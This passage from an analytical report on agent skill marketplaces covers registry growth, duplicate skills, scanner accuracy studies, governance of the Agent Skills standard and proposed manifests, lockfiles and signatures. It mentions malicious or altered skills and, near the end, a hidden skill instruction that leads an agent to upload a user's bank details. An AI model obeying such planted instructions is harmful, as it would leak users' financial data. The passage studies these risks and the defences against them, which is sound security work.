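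The skills were also young, some only weeks old, when the data ends on 23 April 2026, about six months after Anthropic introduced the format. Huang and colleagues found that 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one and conclude that skill authors adjust a skill quickly and then leave it alone. That may be right, but such a short period left little time for long gaps between changes.

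A deleted repository is a clearer sign of trouble than an unchanged skill, which, like an unchanged PyPI package, may simply be finished. In June 2026, *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified 13,564 software engineering skills in four marketplaces and found that the repositories behind 2,067 of them (15%) no longer existed.

Cao and colleagues also looked at version numbers on ClawHub, the only one of the four marketplaces that supplied them. They found 969 software engineering skills with a single version and 12 with more than 20. (JFrog's count of malicious skills was also 969, by coincidence.) The study describes the single-version skills as most of the group, but it doesn't give the total number of ClawHub skills in this analysis, so the percentage can't be calculated.

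The highest number of versions for a single skill was 72. The histories of the skills with the most versions show that some really improved, some mainly gained better documentation, and others were the same skill released repeatedly. A marketplace that rewarded high version numbers would encourage more of these repeat releases.

### Security edits and scanner results

Huang and colleagues also checked whether edits meant to make a skill safer had a measurable effect. A language model labelled 1,156 commits as security improvements, and the researchers confirmed 876 of them by hand. They then ran two scanners on each skill before and after the edit and compared the number of serious findings:

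| Scanner | Fewer findings | No change | More findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

The researchers see a gap between what authors intended and what they achieved, but there are other explanations. If a scanner found nothing serious before the edit, the number of serious findings couldn't go down, and the researchers don't report how often that happened. An edit can also fix a problem that the scanner doesn't check for. And a new line forbidding the agent to run a dangerous command might set off a scanner that searches for that command.

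Testing the skill itself would give a clearer answer. Someone could run the invoice skill in an isolated environment with fake bank details, before and after the edit, and see whether the details still leaked.

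## March to September 2026: the boom slows and the registry's quality signals are tested

Publishing on ClawHub slowed in the spring of 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracked the registry from March to July and found that 63% of the skills listed in June dated from March and April. The totals for SkillsMP and skills.sh, the two big indexes, show no slowdown. The newest figures for ClawHub and SkillsMP, from November, appear in *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for choosing skills from several marketplaces.

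| Marketplace | Date | Listings | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skills.sh | 16 January 2026 | 2,179 | Ling and colleagues |
| skills.sh | 5 February 2026 | 40,285 | Ling and colleagues |
| skills.sh | Late February 2026 | 69,000 | Vercel |
| skills.sh | By October 2026 | 1 million | Jones |
| ClawHub | 2 February 2026 | Just over 3,000 | Product Hunt |
| ClawHub | March 2026 | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
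| ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November 2026 | Over 85,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | 6 June 2026 | 1,640,440 | Jia and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | November 2026 | Over 4 million | Chen and colleagues |
| Not stated | 22 October 2026 | 1 million "published" | Anthropic |

### What each marketplace counts

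The marketplaces overlap, so adding their totals would count many skills more than once. The totals also measure different things: SkillsMP counts files on GitHub, ClawHub counts uploads, and skills.sh counts skills that somebody has installed with Vercel's tool. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* therefore calls skills.sh "a leaderboard, not a registry". Vercel merges the install counts when one owner's skill appears under several names or in several repositories, but copies under different owners presumably stay separate. According to skills.sh, the site also leaves out any skill that fails all of its partners' security audits.

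Anthropic wrote in October, without naming a source, that a million skills had been published and installed nearly 280 million times. SkillsMP alone had listed more than a million by June, so the figure can't cover every public skill. It matches the total for skills.sh, also given in the headline of *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), so Anthropic probably took it from there. If so, a "published" skill is one that at least one person had installed with Vercel's tool.

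Hong and colleagues used an undated copy of the skills.sh catalogue with 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, or about 15 each. On 10 June, the personal wiki jc-aiwiki gave a total of about 610,000 for skills.sh. The wiki labels this number as installs, but it is more likely a count of skills, because the same page lists a single repository with 5.3 million installs.

In July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. The files contained 1,877,981 distinct texts, about one for every two files, even with each edited copy counted as distinct.

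SkillsMP's June total of 1.64 million is much closer to the number of distinct texts than to the number of files. SkillsMP may therefore have been filtering out identical copies at the time, which would explain why Jia and colleagues found so few. If so, a looser filter may account for part of the rise to over four million by November. According to SkillsMP's *Claude Skills Marketplace*, the site also left out repositories with fewer than two stars in its early days, and dropping that rule would also have raised the total.

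### ClawHub's peak in March

Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March and 65,175 in June, a 95% rise in 91 days. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March and about 15,000 from April. People created only a fraction as many listings in May as in March.

ClawHub's growth stayed slower than in March. Between 22 June and 14 July it gained about 4,500 listings, or roughly 205 a day, compared with about 850 a day in March. It lost 1,601 listings over the same period. By November the total had grown by about 17,000 more, at much the same net rate as in early summer.

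Activity around OpenClaw itself followed a similar pattern. In March people opened 11,211 issues (bug reports and requests) and 16,859 proposed code changes in its main repository, more than in any other month of the study. Commits peaked later, at 16,832 in May, and fell to 7,124 in June.

The March count of skills is less certain than the June count because the researchers' June crawl overwrote most of the records from their full crawl in March. They rebuilt the March count from 31,031 skills in the June listings whose creation dates show they existed in March, plus 2,368 others from archived records. The total omits any skill that disappeared in the spring and whose record was lost.

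*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same month, 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, taken from ClawHub's public mirror on GitHub. A later count in March could explain up to 10,000 of the difference, and the mirror may have kept skills that were no longer listed. If 48,682 were the right starting point, the registry would have grown by only 34% by June. The March peak is better supported than the doubling because it is based on the creation dates of listings still visible in June.

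On 7 February, when ClawHub held 5,705 skills, *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* excluded 1,177 of them as possible spam, including test entries and uploads from bulk or bot accounts. It excluded another 492 as duplicates or skills with similar names.

### Where the downloads went

By 22 June ClawHub had recorded 62.3 million downloads. The most downloaded 10% of listings accounted for 46.93% of them and the top 1% for 21.36%, while the least downloaded half accounted for 18.79%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every listing has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one listing has them all, was 0.528.

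The median skill had 515 downloads, and listings in the bottom half averaged about 360, although most skills on ClawHub had never received a star. Mirrors, security scanners and researchers' crawlers may account for many of these downloads. If an average of 200 downloads per listing were automated at every level of popularity, the top tenth of listings would have about 57% of the remaining downloads. Real use could therefore be more concentrated among popular skills than recorded downloads are.

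ClawHub's install counts miss many users. According to OpenClaw, the command-line program reports a user's installed skills only if the user is logged in, runs the `sync` command and hasn't switched reporting off. Xiong and Zhang left install counts out of their analysis because of this undercounting.

### Do popular skills stay listed?

A registry that can't review every skill might use simple data, such as downloads or stars, to decide which ones to trust. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven such features were associated with a skill staying on ClawHub. Of the skills listed on 22 June, 97.54% were still there on 14 July.

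They measured each association with a rank-biserial correlation, *r*. Suppose you pick one listing that stayed and one that disappeared, both at random:

*r* = P(the one that stayed has the higher value) − P(the one that disappeared has the higher value)

An *r* of 0.2 means the listing that stayed has the higher value in 60% of pairs, ignoring ties. An *r* of zero means neither group tends to have higher values.

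The study compared these results with an earlier sample from March, repeated the test on older listings alone, and adjusted for each skill's age. In the last column below, an odds ratio above 1 means skills with more of the feature were more likely to stay.

| Feature | *r*, March sample | *r*, all June listings | *r*, June listings created by March | Age-adjusted odds ratio, all June listings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
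| Downloads (logarithm) | −0.194 | 0.204 | −0.351 | 0.813 |
| Any stars | 0.124 | 0.020 | −0.211 | 0.935 |
| More than one version | 0.380 | 0.005 | −0.084 | 0.966 |
| Number of versions | 0.384 | 0.005 | −0.119 | 0.954 |
| Number of files | 0.245 | 0.114 | −0.018 | 1.044 |
| Any scripts | 0.253 | 0.076 | −0.003 | 1.141 |
| Number of scripts | 0.263 | 0.077 | −0.015 | 1.105 |

In March, skills with several versions were more likely to stay listed. By June that association had almost disappeared, and among older listings it had reversed. The best-performing feature was including a script, with an age-adjusted odds ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.20), but it showed no association among older listings. No feature passed all five checks the researchers had set in advance.

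Among the older June listings, the skills that disappeared usually had more downloads than those that stayed. Across all June listings, the skills that stayed tended to have more downloads, because newer listings have had less time to collect downloads and were more likely to disappear (3.3%, compared with 1.5% of older ones).

Heavily downloaded skills may have been more likely to disappear. Xiong and Zhang class the association with downloads as unstable because its sign changed, but that may be too strict. The association was negative in the March sample, among the older listings and after the adjustment for age, and the only positive value is distorted by age. Moderators might look at popular skills first, or attackers might inflate the download counts of skills that ClawHub later removes. Xiong and Zhang didn't record why any listing disappeared.

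The test also covers only 22 days and is weak evidence about quality, because authors may withdraw good skills and useless ones can stay listed for years. Stars or downloads might still be associated with how well a skill works, which the test did not measure. The results are, however, evidence against using these features to clean up the registry automatically.

Such a rule would also give people a reason to manipulate the numbers. Within days of launching skills.sh, Vercel saw attempts to inflate install counts. It built an AI agent that searches the install data for suspicious patterns, such as installs spread evenly around the clock or several unrelated repositories surging at once. A person checks each report before Vercel reduces a skill's count or excludes the skill from the ranking.

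A ranking of individual skills also doesn't show which ones duplicate each other, even if the numbers behind it haven't been manipulated. Chen and colleagues had Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, search ClawHub for skills to read Excel sales records and draw a bar chart. Three runs produced 11 different recommendations. One run suggested two skills for analysing data, two for drawing charts and a spreadsheet skill that didn't suit the task. Each might deserve a high rank, but someone who installed all five would have two pairs of near-equivalents.

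### Few stars and comments, many privileges

Most ClawHub listings lack user feedback that could help sort them where the metadata can't. In June, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. By contrast, 99.82% named an owner and 99.51% showed the status of at least one automated check.

Xiong and Zhang compared this with what the skills might do. They searched the 64,324 skills with readable files for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands, using passwords or deleting data. They found signs of at least one kind in 85.06% of these skills and of four or more in 25.25%. Signs of shell commands (58.08%) and network access (57.06%) were the most common, and signs of destructive actions were the rarest (1.61%).

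The researchers call this combination a "reviewability gap". The 85.06% is easy to overinterpret because a web address or a block of shell commands is enough for a match. `invoice-check` would match if it merely linked to the tax office's website. Of the 153,986 matches, 153,536 came from such text patterns and only 450 from fields in which an author had declared the capability.

The skills without feedback weren't unusually risky. Of those with neither a star nor a comment, 84.34% had a sign of privileged action, almost the same share as in the whole registry. Skills with comments had signs of slightly more kinds of privileged action on average (2.92, against 2.32 for those without feedback). Someone may have read a skill that has no star, since a careful user can inspect a file without leaving feedback, but a newcomer to ClawHub can't tell whether anyone has.

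### Three scanners and 23,702 disagreements

In June ClawHub showed results from three automated scanners: one based on a large language model, one that uses static analysis, and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security products. Each covered at least 97% of the registry, and 61,990 listings had a clear result from all three.

The scanners' results differed for 23,702 of those listings, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874.

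Most of these flags were mild. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. As on skills.sh, the scanners can disagree without either being wrong, because they check for different things.

To find out which flags were justified, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose exact files they still had, so they kept only listings whose latest version matched their March archive file for file. That left 276 of the 61,990. They drew 180 cases from these, including 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two people with seven and five years' experience judged every case without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 cases deserved a flag.

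The table shows the results, weighted to represent all 276 skills, with 95% intervals in brackets. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of flag-worthy skills that a scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of the other skills that it did not flag.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 67.40% (56–78) | 61.06% (53–70) | 81.28% (76–87) |
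| Static analysis | 74.84% (57–92) | 21.67% (17–27) | 95.38% (92–99) |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% (39–63) | 25.11% (19–31) | 84.54% (81–88) |

Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the skills that deserved a flag. The language-model scanner found the most such skills, but about a third of its flags were wrong. The reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged.

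A flag in this study means that a skill warrants human review, for instance because it poses a risk to privacy or money. This is a much broader criterion than malice. The pool is also very small, at 0.4% of the listings with three results, and includes only skills unchanged since March. It doesn't seem very unrepresentative, though, since 44% of the pool had been flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 39% of the 61,990.

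### How often a flag would be right

The precision of a scanner depends on how many skills deserve a flag in the first place. Take the language-model scanner and a registry of 10,000 skills, 5% of which deserve one:

- 500 skills deserve a flag, and the scanner finds 61.06% of them, or about 305.
- 9,500 don't, and the scanner wrongly flags 18.72% of them (100% − 81.28%), or about 1,778.
- Of the 2,083 flags in total, 305 are right, which is about 15%.

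The same scanner reached 67% in the audit because roughly 39% of the pool deserved a flag.

The 5% is only an assumption, and it doesn't fit ClawHub's own numbers well. At that rate the scanner would have flagged about 21% of the registry, but it flagged more than a third. If its error rates in the pool held everywhere, around 40% of all listings would deserve a flag by the reviewers' broad standard. Alternatively, the scanner may raise more false alarms outside the pool. In either case, a registry that used these flags to block skills would block a large part of its catalogue.

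### Tests on known malware

In November Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how well scanners separate malicious skills from benign ones in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub and collected the audit reports of two newer scanners. NVIDIA's skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it analysed and reported a low-risk or higher finding for 91.4%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported such a finding for 55.2%.

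The researchers then tested six scanners on seven collections of skills. Cisco's skill-scanner, paired with the language model Qwen3.6, did best among the scanners that marketplaces use. It missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. A community-made scanner called skill-vetter, which no marketplace had adopted, missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%.

These results are far better than those in the June audit, but the test was easier. Yang and colleagues left out skills that were risky without bad intent or whose intent was unclear. Such skills probably cause many of the false alarms in a real registry. Malware is also much rarer in a marketplace than in a test set. If one skill in 300 is malicious, as the broad surveys suggest, fewer than 2% of the Cisco scanner's flags would be correct, and fewer than 5% of skill-vetter's.

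The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. On one collection of real malicious skills, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. A marketplace that switched models to save money could lose most of its protection.

Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. Some rules treated the word "ignore" as a sign of prompt injection. Scanners also sometimes detected a malicious instruction but let the malware through, either because they rated the instruction too minor to block or because a second review by the language model dismissed it. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these mistakes, its average F1 score rose in eight of nine settings.

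People don't always agree on what is malicious either. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu's team had confirmed as malicious in January and agreed on only 95. A scanner's error rate therefore depends on whose labels it is tested against.

In February, Vercel described a different test for skills.sh. Claude reviewed each skill on its first install and whenever its files changed, judging whether a user could understand what the skill would do by reading it. The test allowed skills to read passwords but not to run hidden or encoded commands. This should avoid many false alarms about legitimate tools. Vercel reported only one trial, in which the system caught a malicious skill that Vercel had written. The altered Paperclip skills stayed on the site for about three weeks in July, so the review had either changed by then or missed them.

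### Data that ClawHub withdrew

Outsiders can check these signals only while a registry publishes the data, and ClawHub withdrew two sources during Xiong and Zhang's study. The first was the public GitHub repository of the registry's skill files. The researchers copied it on 20 March but could no longer open it by their June update, and it was still inaccessible on 19 July.

The second was the text of users' comments. ClawHub's pages showed comments in March, when the researchers collected them. Later, both the pages and the API stopped supplying the text and gave only the number of comments on each skill, so visitors to the live site can no longer tell whether a comment warned of a problem or just thanked the author.

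The researchers don't know why either source disappeared. ClawHub may have had good reason, since a public archive can keep malware available after its listing is gone. But the loss makes checks like the June audit harder, because that audit relied on an archived copy of each skill. It also prevents other researchers from reconstructing the March registry from ClawHub itself. Yang and colleagues' collection shows that the site remained open to crawlers, so researchers can still take new snapshots.

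### ClawHub and SkillsMP compared

In October, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared 2,362 listings from the ClawHub registry with 3,947 from the SkillsMP index in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They had a language model read every file in each skill and ran nearly every skill in an isolated environment. They scored skills separately for "threat", meaning signs of malicious intent, and "risk", meaning how much damage a skill's abilities could do, whatever its author intended.

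| Measure | ClawHub | SkillsMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of threat | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Risk | 65.6% | 39.0% |
| Listings that declare pre-approved tools | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| Of those, declarations that leave out something the skill can do | 88% | 31% |

ClawHub looks safer on the first measure and more dangerous on the second, but neither result shows which way of admitting skills works better. SkillsMP may list more style guides and reference notes, which can't do much harm. The threat rates also depend on which listings the researchers sampled. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% when they had scanned 862 listings and fell to 3.6% after they added 1,500 more, so the rate among the added listings must have been about 2%.

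Popularity was an unreliable signal here too. Pandey and colleagues divided each marketplace's listings into three bands, by stars on SkillsMP and by downloads on ClawHub. From the least to the most popular band, the threat rate on SkillsMP went from 5.8% to 7.4% to 6.6%. On ClawHub it fell from 4.6% to 2.9% to 2.0%, though only the difference between the lowest and highest bands was statistically clear. Risk, as distinct from the threat rate, rose with popularity on both sites, probably because people prefer skills that do more. The sample excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones, so it can't show whether these patterns hold for them.

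The threat rates probably overstate the amount of malware. About a third of the skills with a threat signal were offensive security tools, which professionals use for legitimate tests. The researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand and gave no precision figure. They read 140 randomly chosen skills from the benign group in full and found no missed threat. Repeat scans gave the same verdict in 84% of 89 cases. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it.

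Even the marketplaces' own checks are hard to confirm. Pandey and colleagues, citing SkillsMP's documentation, report that it scans skills when users install them, but Yang and colleagues list it as having no scanner. For ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found no documented requirement for review before publication, while Yang and colleagues found three scanners in use. These findings could both be correct if ClawHub publishes skills first and scans them afterwards. A user would have to install a skill to test SkillsMP's claim.

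## October 2026: who sets the rules for the format and for the registries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now controls the format of a skill. The operators of ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsMP and the vendors' plugin directories still decide who may publish, whether and when to scan skills, what to review and how to treat copies.

### What Anthropic handed over

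Anthropic donated the Agent Skills name and logo, the GitHub organisation that holds the specification, and the project's web domain. Anyone could already use the specification under an open licence, so the donation mainly transferred control over future changes. According to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), the standard had no technical charter or release schedule in August. People made proposals in a GitHub discussion thread. Willison had guessed in December 2025 that the standard would end up at the foundation.

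Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to OpenAI, it operates as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. On the day of the handover, the foundation announced that it now has ten projects, including MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argued for neutral ownership in a keynote speech, saying that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property" (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026).

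Jones says a technical steering committee will guide the standard. Its maintainers include engineers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, and Mahesh Murag, who was a product manager there when the standard came out. So Anthropic will probably keep much of its influence, although its rivals now have a formal part in the decisions.

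Anthropic proposed starting with versioned releases of the specification, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write or install skills. Versioned releases would let agent developers state which edition of the format they support, but they wouldn't give individual skills a version number unless a later edition made that field compulsory. The proposal process matters more for copies and dependencies, because people could use it to request fields the format lacks. Marketplaces could ignore the security guidance.

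Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that Anthropic gave no timetable for any of this. Two days after the handover, the Agent Skills specification still had no version number, and no versioned release appears to have followed by early December.

### A format without a catalogue

Anthropic's handover included no catalogue of skills. According to a May 2026 copy of the project's contributor guide, Agent Skills doesn't accept skill submissions because it doesn't maintain a community directory, though this may change. The foundation therefore can't remove a malicious skill from ClawHub or decide who gets the name `invoice-check`. It owns the Agent Skills name and logo, so it could perhaps let only marketplaces with certain safeguards use them, but Anthropic's roadmap contains no such plan.

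The foundation's MCP project does have an official registry for MCP servers. Its moderators remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and under the project's policy users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The project relies on npm, PyPI and similar registries to check the underlying software, or on other catalogues to check the entries again. Most skills come straight from GitHub repositories, without such checks. An official skill registry run the same way could give each skill a unique name and a version history, but it would add little review.

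MCP servers can now also deliver skills. The MCP project finished an extension for this in September; *Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026) had described it as a proposal in June. When an agent connects to a server, it reads an index of the server's skills and fetches the full text of one only when a task needs it. A payment company could supply its refund instructions this way and correct them in one place, so users wouldn't need copies that go out of date.

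But the company could also change the instructions after a user had approved them, as Lentzsch and colleagues did with their Alexa trip planner. Jones asks whether an agent should trust a skill automatically because it comes from a connected server, and whether a company's administrators should be able to approve, block or pin it. Duplicates also remain a problem, since the payment company's `refund-processing` skill might cover how refunds work while the customer's own skill of that name covers who must approve them. The working group behind the extension can document good practice for such cases, but under its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, it can't require agents to behave in a particular way.

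### A second standard outside the foundation

On 6 August 2026, Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for plugins that contain skills, MCP servers or both. Google joined as a maintainer the same day, according to *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026). Anthropic wasn't involved. The project has its own steering committee outside the foundation.

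The format removes one source of duplication. Developers who published a plugin for several agents previously had to maintain a separate manifest for each, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). With Agent Plugins, one manifest works in every compatible agent. At launch these included ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but not Claude Code. Apache Magpie, a project that publishes skills for many agents, therefore still ships two kinds of manifest.

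The new manifest requires only two fields, the version of the Agent Plugins specification and the plugin's name, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*. A valid plugin can therefore omit its own version number, its dependencies and the source of its skills.

Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains which decisions the standard's designers left to others. Each agent's developer controls installation, updates, permissions and isolation. Catalogues help people find plugins, while publishers and agent developers must settle questions of identity, signatures and trust. Meeting the standard does not entitle a plugin to a listing in any directory.

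### The marketplaces' rules compared

The table uses the eight jobs from the comparison of app stores and package registries. It leaves out the plugin directories of OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft. A dash means the table gives no rule for that job, though the marketplace may have one.

| Job | ClawHub | skills.sh | SkillsMP | Anthropic's plugin directories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify publishers | GitHub account of a minimum age | Owner of the source repository | Owner of the GitHub repository | Anthropic chooses the official entries |
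| Keep names unique | Package prefixes belong to their owners; staff settle disputes | Listings can share a name | Listings can share a name | Only Anthropic can use the official directory's name |
| Record versions | Release records that nobody can alter | Installer keeps a lockfile | – | Community catalogue pins each entry to an exact state of its source |
| Mark what is replaced | New versions of the same skill only | Update command, for the same source only | – | Automatic updates from most official marketplaces |
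| Review before listing | Automated audits, possibly after publication | Outside scanners; no listing for a skill that fails every audit | Researchers disagree on whether it scans | Anthropic selects official entries and screens community ones |
| Remove after listing | Staff can hide, quarantine or delete | Vercel removed altered copies after a report | Removed malicious skills after a report | – |
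| Warn existing users | – | – | – | – |
| Hear appeals | Owners can ask for a new scan and sometimes appeal | – | – | – |

The entries in the "mark what is replaced" row all concern new versions from the same source, so they don't help a user who has one of several competing copies. The row on warnings has no entries.

ClawHub's written rules cover most of the jobs. ClawHub accepts skills and plugins that are "useful, understandable, and published in good faith", according to OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*. According to an error message in ClawHub's documentation, only someone with access to the owner account `@openclaw` can publish a package whose name starts with `@openclaw`. This stops a stranger from posing as that owner, but presumably not from publishing the same files under their own prefix.

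According to OpenClaw, people who think somebody has taken their organisation's name can submit proof to ClawHub's staff, who can transfer, rename, hide or quarantine it. Copyright complaints go through a separate process. Both processes depend on the affected person finding the copy, and an author whose skill appears under a new name may never know the copy exists.

For each audit, ClawHub shows a risk level for how much power the skill has and a status for what the user should do. A skill that publishes posts might have a medium risk and the status "Review", because it does what it claims but acts through the user's account. This is clearer than a single warning. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary, which should reduce false alarms but gives cautious users less information. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that an audit is "not a guarantee".

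If ClawHub flags a skill wrongly, its owner can request a new scan with one command. Owners may also be able to appeal, and OpenClaw advises them to explain what they have changed or why the flag is a mistake. Users can report misleading descriptions, impersonation and undeclared passwords to ClawHub. OpenClaw says ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch other people's skills, so users have to contact the publisher about a security flaw in a skill's own code. If twelve people have published copies of `invoice-check` with the same flaw, each of them has to be persuaded to fix it.

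Anthropic puts more of the responsibility on publishers by contract. Under its software directory terms, publishers promise to give accurate information, provide a privacy policy if they collect personal data, and indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their software. Someone who shares a page of instructions for free may be more hesitant than a company to accept this open-ended liability.

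### Private catalogues and approved lists

Some companies run their own skill catalogues. Engineers at Block share hundreds of skills, for tasks such as reviewing code and dealing with outages, and use them with whichever agent they prefer. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees in any role can submit a skill through the document app Notion, and a person reviews it before it reaches colleagues' agents. BetterFutureLabs updates its code review skill whenever a review finds a recurring fault that the skill missed, then distributes the new version to the whole team.

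A private catalogue makes several of the eight jobs easier because the company knows who its publishers are, can choose one version of each skill and can replace it on every machine. Administrators on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can push skills to all their users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. A public marketplace doesn't have that control over its users' computers.

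An approved list can be simple. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends keeping skills in a Git repository, giving each an owner, and reviewing every change against a short security checklist. Employees then install one exact version, whose fingerprint the company has recorded. Trent estimates that most teams would get 80% of the benefit this way without new infrastructure, but he gives no measurements.

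The gaps in the format still affect private catalogues. Google Cloud's *Frontmatter*, part of the documentation for its skill registry, lists the fields that the registry extracts from a SKILL.md file: name, description, licence, compatibility note and free-form metadata. None is specifically for dependencies or origin, so a company that adapts a public skill has to note the source elsewhere or invent its own label for it.

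It isn't clear how well private catalogues work in practice. The examples from Block, Brainlabs and BetterFutureLabs come from Jones, a vice president of the foundation that promotes the format, and she doesn't report how many of their skills duplicate one another or go unused. Two departments can write separate invoice skills as easily as two strangers can, but somebody inside a company has the authority to merge them.

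### Recording what a skill needs

Jia and colleagues propose that registries require a typed manifest. This would list skills, packages and services separately, with a source and version for each. For the invoice skill, it might look like this invented example:

```yaml
skillDependencies:
  - name: currency-rates
    source: example-owner/finance-skills
    version: "2.1"
packageDependencies:
  - name: pdf-reader
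    source: PyPI
    version: "5.0.2"
serviceDependencies:
  - name: purchase-orders
    source: company MCP server
    version: "1.4"
```

An installer could then fetch the right `currency-rates` from the twelve skills with that name. A program could also use such manifests to build a bill of materials, a list of everything a skill uses, including the dependencies of its dependencies. Jia and colleagues designed SkillBOM, a version for skills that is compatible with the lists many companies already keep for their software.

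A manifest could reveal many dependencies that users can't see now. Among skills with dependencies, 22.42% use packages that come only through another skill, according to Jia and colleagues. But a manifest helps only if it is complete, and an optional one would probably stay empty in most skills, because few authors use a dependency field today. It would be more practical for a marketplace to draft the manifest with an analyser like the one in that study and ask the skill's author to correct it. About 8% of the analyser's findings were wrong in the study's test, so some authors would have mistakes to fix.

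They also want installers to treat skills that refer to one another as a group and to block an installation if a required member is missing. This could backfire where the links only suggest further reading. For instance, installing all 140 skills in the bitcoin group would add 7,000 to 14,000 tokens of descriptions to every session.

A third proposal is an audit command like npm's, which would check everything a user has installed against a list of known problems. It would fill part of the empty row on warnings. Someone would have to maintain that list, and the list would need to identify skills by source and fingerprint because so many share a name.

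### Lockfiles and signatures

Jia and colleagues recommend that developers use a lockfile that records the exact version, repository and path of each skill that another skill uses. This is probably the easiest fix, since ClawHub's and Vercel's installers already write lockfiles. But the records have to be right. According to a bug report that Jia and colleagues cite, an experimental install command in Vercel's tool dropped part of a skill's path from its lockfile.

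Like keeping a saved copy, fixing the version protects users from later tampering but also delays corrections.

A signature can prove who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Users of Apache Magpie, for example, can install its skills from a signed release. Signing takes more work than most authors put into a skill, so adoption may be slow. Even on PyPI, which has better tools for signing, most uploads in 2025 had no signed statement of origin.

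Signatures also don't show who wrote something first. The attacker who copied Paperclip could have validly signed every copy with the look-alike account, and users would still have had to notice that it was the wrong account. For copied skills, a signature is useful mainly when there is also a record of the original.

### Grouping copies and tracing them

Zhu and colleagues propose grouping copies behind one entry, and a marketplace that did this could start with identical files. In the *GitSkills* collection, showing each text once would hide about half the entries without anyone having to judge their quality.

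Edited copies are harder to group, because someone has to decide which version comes first. Length and popularity are poor guides. Running the same tasks with each version would be fairer, but it would cost money and require the marketplace to write tasks for each family. Grouping can also go wrong if the criteria for linking versions are too loose, as in the clone study's giant cluster.

Credit matters because a marketplace may show an adapted version of a skill before the original. The George Washington University essayist made a skill for reviewing scientific writing, which now has more than a hundred forks. Duncan Brown of Syracuse University made one of them, adding advice for physicists and recording his changes and the reasons for them in a `HISTORY.md` file. That took some extra effort, but anyone who finds his version can tell where it came from and choose between it and the original.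 A required "adapted from" field would give programs the same information, although people who copy without credit would presumably leave it blank or lie.

When a reviewer finds a dangerous instruction, the marketplace could check similar skills, even those with no recorded link to the first, and alert the publishers and users of any that share it. Reaching users is harder because ClawHub has no complete record of who has installed a skill. An installer could instead download a list of fingerprints of dangerous files and compare it with the files on the user's machine, so the marketplace wouldn't need that record. But changing a single character in a file would evade an exact match, so reviewers would have to keep adding new copies to the list.

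### Limits that the agent's software enforces

The software that runs an agent, often called its host, can block an action regardless of the skill's instructions. For the invoice skill, the host could allow access to the invoices folder and the company's order system and block all other network traffic. A hidden instruction to upload bank details would then fail even if the model followed it.

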